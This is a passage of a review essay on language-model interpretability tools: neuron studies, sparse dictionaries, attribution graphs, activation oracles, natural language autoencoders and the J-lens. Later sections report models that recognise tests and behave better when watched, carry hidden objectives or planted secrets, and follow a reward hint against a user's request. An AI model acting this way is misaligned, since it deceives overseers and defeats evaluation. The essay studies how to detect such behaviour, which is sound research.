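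The study did not measure meaning, so none of this contradicts the claim that single neurons have single meanings. The group plans to test the 90% figure separately. The study's result still affects how people can use neurons with clear meanings, because fully explaining one prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model would require combining about 286,000 activations.

### Hunches, percentages and unusual text

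Other researchers objected mainly to how much people were reading into the essay. MIT Technology Review collected several responses in October, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises them. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly.

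Potts's first complaint was fair in October, and the November studies have answered part of it. They do less to answer Hilton, because a catalogue of what neurons respond to falls far short of explaining how a model reaches its answers. Nanda's view fits his team's earlier decision, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), to move away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards solving particular safety problems. A team that no longer depends on a complete account of a network has less reason to change its plans when neurons turn out to be easier to interpret than expected.

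Cammarata accepts some of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

The pseudonymous researcher testingthewaters (2026) asks, in a reply titled *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, which texts the results are based on. Interpretability is partly meant to anticipate behaviour that nobody has seen yet, so the researcher suggests testing neurons on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to get round its safeguards. The researcher also proposes, as a sensible minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

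This seems a serious gap, because an average over ordinary text can hide a rare failure. Suppose removing weak activations adds 5 to the loss on one token in 10,000. The average loss rises by only 0.0005, which is too small to notice beside the 0.058 in the earlier example. But the weak activations matter a great deal if those tokens determine whether the model helps with an attack.

### What counts as one meaning

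The studies count different things, so their percentages don't measure progress on a single scale:

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 project | Neurons in GPT-2 with a sufficiently good explanation | about 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Poles in Qwen3-32B with one main job | about 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons with one mode, or one that has nearly all the effect | a majority |
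| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases where a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once | about 1% or fewer |

Counting poles instead of whole neurons makes neurons look easier to interpret. A neuron with one role when it is positive and an unrelated role when it is negative counts as two clear poles, although a person would say it has two meanings. And if one pole in ten is unclear, up to a fifth of neurons could have an unclear pole.

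Researchers also have to decide how weak an activation to consider. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. A researcher who looked only at strong activations would see a neuron for the Titanic alone. He says that the share of neurons with one meaning changes with this threshold, and that he gave a single number mainly because early readers felt lost without one. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that even neurons important for one concept respond to others, and that each concept tends to have its own range of activation strengths with little overlap. If so, a high threshold could hide a neuron's second meaning.

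The number of meanings also depends on what the researcher treats as related. The Goodfire paper describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. A researcher could count two meanings, or one, since Colorado has tornadoes and both words contain "ado". Similarly, "John" counts as one meaning if the researcher looks at what the neuron outputs and two if they look at what activates it.

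*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that whether neurons have several meanings and whether networks use superposition are separate questions, so a clear answer to the first would not settle the second. A network with two neurons and two features can store each feature as an equal mixture of both neurons. Both neurons are then polysemantic, but nothing is in superposition, because there are as many neurons as features. The reverse can also happen, in a sense. A network could have neurons that are easy to describe and still store some features as combinations of them, just as a screen has only red, green and blue dots but shows orange by combining them.

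### Experiments that could settle it

Elhage and colleagues confirmed superposition in very small networks that served as known specimens, but this doesn't show that large language models use it often. The neuron studies have stronger evidence from interventions and from agreement between different groups and models. Their subject is also more stable, since everyone who examines Qwen3-32B finds the same neurons, while two teams that train dictionaries on a single model get partly different latents.

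The AI agent that writes the descriptions is now the instrument that most needs testing, because it may find a common theme where none exists. A researcher could check this with a known specimen, made by adding together the activations of two neurons with unrelated descriptions, such as chess and rainfall, and presenting the sum as a single neuron. Agents would then judge a mixture of real and fake neurons without knowing which were which. This is a harder test than using a random direction, which mixes so many neurons that it may look incoherent to anyone.

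Suppose agents recognise every neuron that has one job, but also report one job for a share f of the fakes. If they report one job for 90% of real neurons, the true share of real neurons with one job is (0.9 − f) / (1 − f). This is 89% if f is 5%, and 50% if f is 80%.

Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations of the network itself by retraining it from different random starting values. The pairings should change from one network to the next if unrelated things share a neuron only because there was room, but recur if they share it because both contain a V. Suppose cars make up 5% of the possible partners for cat faces. The two would then be paired by chance in about one network out of 20, so finding the pair in ten of the 20 would be strong evidence for a shared shape.

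Superposition is not completely random either, because it favours pairs that seldom appear together. The researchers would therefore have to compare cars with other things that appear with cats just as rarely. They should also record which of those things contain a V before they look at the neurons. Cammarata already retrains vision networks of this size, so the experiment is feasible. The results may well differ between neurons, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

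## Judging an instrument by its discoveries

Researchers could test an instrument on known specimens and blanks for years without learning anything new about neural networks. This is one reason Lindsey and colleagues prefer to judge a method by its discoveries, as people judge a microscope. Whether that test is sound depends on how researchers know the discoveries are real.

In August 1609 Galileo took a group of Venetian senators up a tower and showed them ships through his telescope, about two hours before they could see the ships with the naked eye. The senators could check what the telescope showed by waiting for the ships to come closer. The following January he saw moons around Jupiter, which nobody could see without a telescope. If the moons had been his only evidence, the argument would have been circular, because it would have used the telescope to show that the moons were real and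 the moons to show that the telescope was good. The ships gave people an independent reason to trust the telescope, though not a conclusive one, since it might work on ships and fail on planets.

A discovery should also be hard to make without the instrument. A telescope that showed only ships already in the harbour would be accurate but unnecessary. Interpretability researchers therefore compare their tools with baselines, simpler methods that might do the same job.

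### What attribution graphs have found

Readers can check one discovery from the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku with simple arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts with no visible sum. One such text was a table of astronomical measurements in which each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The latest period had started at minute 6, so it should end at about minute 45, and the latent was active just where the model had to predict that number.

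Another text was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the latent with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998. Few people would have guessed that a model adds numbers to date a citation, and the sums are correct whether or not the dictionary is any good. The researchers say only that such a sum is "often" present where the latent is active, and it would help to know how often.

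The best-known discovery in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" concerns rhyme. The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". They expected it to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. But in the attribution graph, latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

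To test this, they suppressed the "rabbit" latents at the line break, and the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The words before the rhyme also changed. They also activated a latent for "green" from another poem, which made the model end the line with "green", but only if they did this at the line break. If the latent only made the word more likely, activating it later in the line should have worked too. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a latent for "rabbit" or "green" produced the intended last word 70% of the time. In one printed example, the model ended the line with "hare" instead of "rabbit", which suggests that the latent represents the animal as well as the word.

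The resulting lines are strong evidence that the model can plan a rhyme, because anyone can read them without interpreting the transcoder's latents. But the interventions that produced them relied on latents from a single transcoder. A researcher could avoid that by copying the whole activation at the line break from one poem into another, then checking whether the model completes the second poem with the first one's rhyme.

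It is less clear how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have missed the plan, or the model may not have made one. The 70% success rate suggests that the model can often follow a plan it is given, but isn't evidence that it usually makes its own.

Attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how often they would find a meaningless graph satisfying. If 5% of meaningless graphs would satisfy them, at most about 5 of every 25 insights are false, but if 20% would, as many as 20 of the 25 could be. Testing some of the insights by intervention lowers this risk, but the researchers did not report that the quarter included only insights that had passed such a test.

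### Sparse dictionaries against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse dictionaries, then tested whether they were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025). Some requests were disguised with jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get round a model's safeguards. The team trained detectors on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 examples, and tested them on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

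The researchers expected dictionaries to do well on the new examples, because a detector that uses a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in its training data than a linear probe, which can use every number in the activation. But the linear probe was almost perfect on the new examples, scoring above 0.999. The score is the chance that a random harmful request ranks above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

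The best single latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A detector with about 20 latents fitted the training data well but was clearly worse than the probe on the new examples. Training the dictionaries further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations scored 0.048 lower on the new examples than one trained on the real activations, so the dictionaries had also lost some of the relevant information. If the probe trained on real activations put one pair in a thousand in the wrong order, the one trained on rebuilt activations would do so for about 49.

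Other tests gave similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries with simple baselines on 113 sets of labelled text and found that the dictionaries had no overall advantage. The team's informal account, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes how promising results kept disappearing once they found a strong enough baseline. This is a good reason to be cautious about any success that a researcher has not compared with a strong baseline.

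The DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic research on dictionaries but did not call dictionaries useless. Their project produced a small discovery. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and similar accidents before training the final detectors, and the corrections probably helped the linear probe as well. Anyone could confirm the discovery by reading the requests, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that a simpler method could reveal similar problems.

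Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in June 2025, in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, that the failures came from tasks where the researcher names a concept in advance and wants to detect it, add it to a model's output or remove it. A dictionary has a disadvantage in these tasks because the rebuilt activation can't contain more information than the original. The successes came from tasks where the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for, such as finding concepts that predict which news headlines people click on, or that a model represents while it writes a poem.

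Nanda, who led the team that reported the negative results, makes much the same distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The distinction seems right as a guide to how people should use dictionaries. But Peng and colleagues made it after seeing which tasks had worked, so the test is whether dictionaries keep succeeding on new tasks of the second kind. Dictionaries also need to be compared with strong baselines on those tasks, as the question marks show. Once a dictionary has suggested a concept, that concept is known, and the researcher can check it with a probe.

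### Activation oracles

A person has to interpret latents and graphs. Several newer tools give their results in ordinary words, which makes the tools much easier to use but also makes their mistakes harder to notice.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. An oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. A researcher gives it one or more activations and a question in plain English, such as whether a text is positive, and it writes an answer. To insert an activation v, the method adds it to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token near the start of the network:

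h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

This gives every inserted activation the same length as h, so the oracle receives only its direction. That is convenient, but it can magnify noise. For example, researchers sometimes give an oracle the difference between two models' activations. If the models hardly differ, that difference may be mostly noise, but the oracle still receives it at the same length as h.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. These were questions about the instructions a chatbot had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. They then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without using it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability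 method. On a test involving hidden instructions, the scores were 59% and 52%.

These are real advances on a hard task, but in the first test the oracle still named the wrong word about four times out of five. Its wrong answers would have been as fluent as its right ones, because nobody had trained it to express doubt.

An oracle can also answer correctly by recovering the text that produced the activation, in which case the researcher learns nothing that reading the text would not have shown. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about invented people and then gave them only a person's name. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% without the training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35% correctly.

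Another possibility is that the oracle answers from its own knowledge. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracle's own knowledge dominated its answers on topics that Chinese models censor. An oracle did better when asked why a model had changed its mind while reasoning, but mostly by repeating nearby keywords. The forum version, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, also reports vague answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports that better training data modestly reduced vagueness and false claims.

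A simple blank control would be to ask the oracle the same question with no activation, or with one from an unrelated text. If the answer stays the same, it did not come from the original activation.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, and researchers have few of those for the most interesting questions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that nobody can directly check whether a description of an activation is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation represents. The natural language autoencoder therefore uses a different test. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs. A second model, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to reduce

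loss = ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor. This has the form of a sparse autoencoder with English text in place of the latents.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that the two models produced nonsense if training began from plain copies. The researchers therefore first trained the verbalizer to imitate summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which saw only the text and was asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read. After this step the rebuilt activations captured 30 to 40% of the variance, and further training raised this to between 60 and 80%. The verbalizer's paragraphs kept the style of the summaries, so if they sound like an account of somebody's thoughts, that is partly because the researchers requested summaries of that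 kind.

The models might have developed a code in which ordinary words had hidden meanings. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The activations it rebuilt were only slightly worse, so most of the information was probably in the plain meaning of the text.

The descriptions still contain many false details. For a text about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Such errors can survive training because "Joseon historical records" may be enough to rebuild most of the activation, and naming the wrong source adds little error. Claims about the general subject were right more often than specific ones, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, so it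 is unknown how often the tool is wrong about what the model was planning or suspecting, which is what people most want to learn from it.

#### Discoveries that others could check

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Long before the model replied, the tool's descriptions repeatedly referred to the user's first language as Russian. The researchers suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such examples. Anyone with access to the data can confirm this without the tool. The discovery may not have been hard to make without the tool either, because a researcher who saw the model answer in Russian might well have searched the data for English questions with Russian answers.

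Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the rhyme about the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the tool's description of the model's activation already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. The model ended its line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The planning result therefore holds for a second model and a second kind of tool. Both studies came from Anthropic and used the same couplet, so they don't show how common planning is.

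Adding "mouse" to an activation might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". Another experiment avoided this problem. The model's instructions hinted that it would be rewarded for even numbers, and it gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, the experiment is fragile, because the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

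#### Suspicions that a model keeps to itself

Developers want to know when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may then behave better than usual. There is no independent record of what a model suspects, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction. The measure rose when they pushed the model's activations towards "this is a test", and it stayed level or fell when they made the test questions more realistic. It was above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those the model never mentioned a suspicion.

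The researchers counted a conversation as suspicious if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test. If one description in a thousand mentions a test by mistake, this rule will flag about 5% of conversations (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). They found 4% in ordinary programming sessions and treated this as the background level. They recommend using the measure only for comparisons, which seems right, since in one test it also missed suspicions that the model had openly stated.

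In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model with a hidden objective, like the one in the 2025 blind audit. Agents with a natural language autoencoder sometimes found the objective without seeing the training data. Sparse dictionaries did not reliably help in any version of the experiment. That last result is a problem for Peng and colleagues' reply, because finding a hidden objective is clearly a search for an unknown concept.

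But the comparison favours the newer tool in one respect. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already had that model's knowledge in its weights. It sometimes named the fictional study that had taught the model its objective. The name might have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. Researchers could test this by giving the same verbalizer activations from a normal model. If it still mentioned the study, its weights would be the more likely source.

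### The J-lens and its successors

The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to translate the contributions of neurons, produces a list of words rather than paragraphs. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026. It measures the average effect of activations, over many texts, on what a model eventually writes, and so identifies the concepts that the model is ready to put into words (*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026).

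The method's full name is Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table in which each entry is the rate at which one output number changes as one input number changes. The method averages these tables over many tokens to get one fixed table for each layer. A researcher multiplies an activation by the table for its layer and reads off the words with the highest scores.

This procedure can mislead even though it involves no writer who could invent details. Every activation has some highest-scoring words, including an activation made of random numbers. The average may also be wrong for the text at hand if the model uses a direction differently there. Finally, a reader who sees a list such as "Spanish", "test" and "trick" may think of a sentence that connects the words, and the method doesn't check whether that sentence is right.

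A few bad measurements can also distort the average. Suppose a small push in one direction makes "Spanish" more likely at 99 tokens, with a slope of 0.5 at each, but one noisy token gives a slope of −60. The average is (49.5 − 60) / 100, or about −0.1, so the lens would score this direction as evidence against "Spanish".

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two successors that address such problems. The R-lens uses a different rule for tracing effects back through the layers. The J++ lens adopts this rule, sorts the activations into groups and calculates a table for each group. It then combines the tables using learned weights, which mostly drop the groups that give poor readings, and filters out words that keep appearing for no good reason. In their tests, the J++ lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. This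 is an improvement if the tests have known answers, but a filter that removed strange-looking words would also make it harder to notice when the lens had failed.

Researchers have tested the J-lens mainly by intervention. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment that disrupted what the lens showed about Spanish. The model could still process the language automatically but was less able to report it or reason about it, which is a more specific effect than general damage to the model would have. Anthropic also published outside commentaries, including one by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) and one by Nanda. Nanda's includes a replication of some of the findings on an open model, which makes the J-lens one of the few tools here that another laboratory has tested in this way.

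### A turn towards practical uses

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda's team at DeepMind explained why they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now measure progress on practical tasks with clear results. They thought they had learned little in their first months of work on dictionaries because they had measured how well the dictionaries reconstructed activations, not what anyone could do with them.

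In their main example, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for harmful behaviour and found none, partly because the model often recognised the tests. Researchers calculated a direction for "this is a test" from the difference between activations on contrasting prompts, and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Nanda points out that this required none of the field's more ambitious methods.

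Work at Anthropic has moved in a similar direction. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues called their method a "stepping stone" and thought they would probably share significantly different methods later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one such method, the natural language autoencoder, to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They plan to use it in future audits to check for unspoken suspicions of being tested. It can suggest what an activation represents, but it does not show the steps a model takes to reach an answer.

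Not everyone agrees with this shift. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers are still finding simpler and more accurate circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a tool that reports in words can make up the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. A commenter on DeepMind's announcement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their work would be good for.

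### A long interval or a dead end

Supporters of the microscope comparison can reply that biology was slow too. Cell theory came 174 years after Hooke's drawings, and anyone who had judged the microscope after three years, or even a hundred, would have underrated it. Anthropic's first large study of sparse dictionaries appeared only in 2023. Nanda's team has not ruled out a full account, but it wants results before AI becomes much more capable, a deadline early microscopists did not have.

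This reply is fair, but it could equally be used to defend a useless instrument. Blondlot could also have asked for more time to study N-rays. If the comparison allows for any delay, slow progress can't count for or against it. The DeepMind team's change of course is at least evidence about the near future, because the team knows the tools well and had good reasons to want them to succeed.

A better way to judge whether an instrument is progressing slowly or leading nowhere is to check whether its findings hold up when the instrument changes. Biologists with better lenses still saw Hooke's boxes, although they described them differently. The planned rhyme has held up through one such change, appearing first in attribution graphs and then with a natural language autoencoder. Many individual latents don't reappear even when researchers retrain the same dictionary. So far, the tools may have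 been better at finding steps in a model's computation than the basic units that make up those steps.

An interpretability tool's record of discoveries would be easier to judge if researchers wrote down the claims they based on it before checking them. A laboratory that uses these tools every day could log each checkable claim, such as one about the training data, and count how many were right. It could also ask a colleague to investigate the same cases without the tool, to find out which discoveries needed it.
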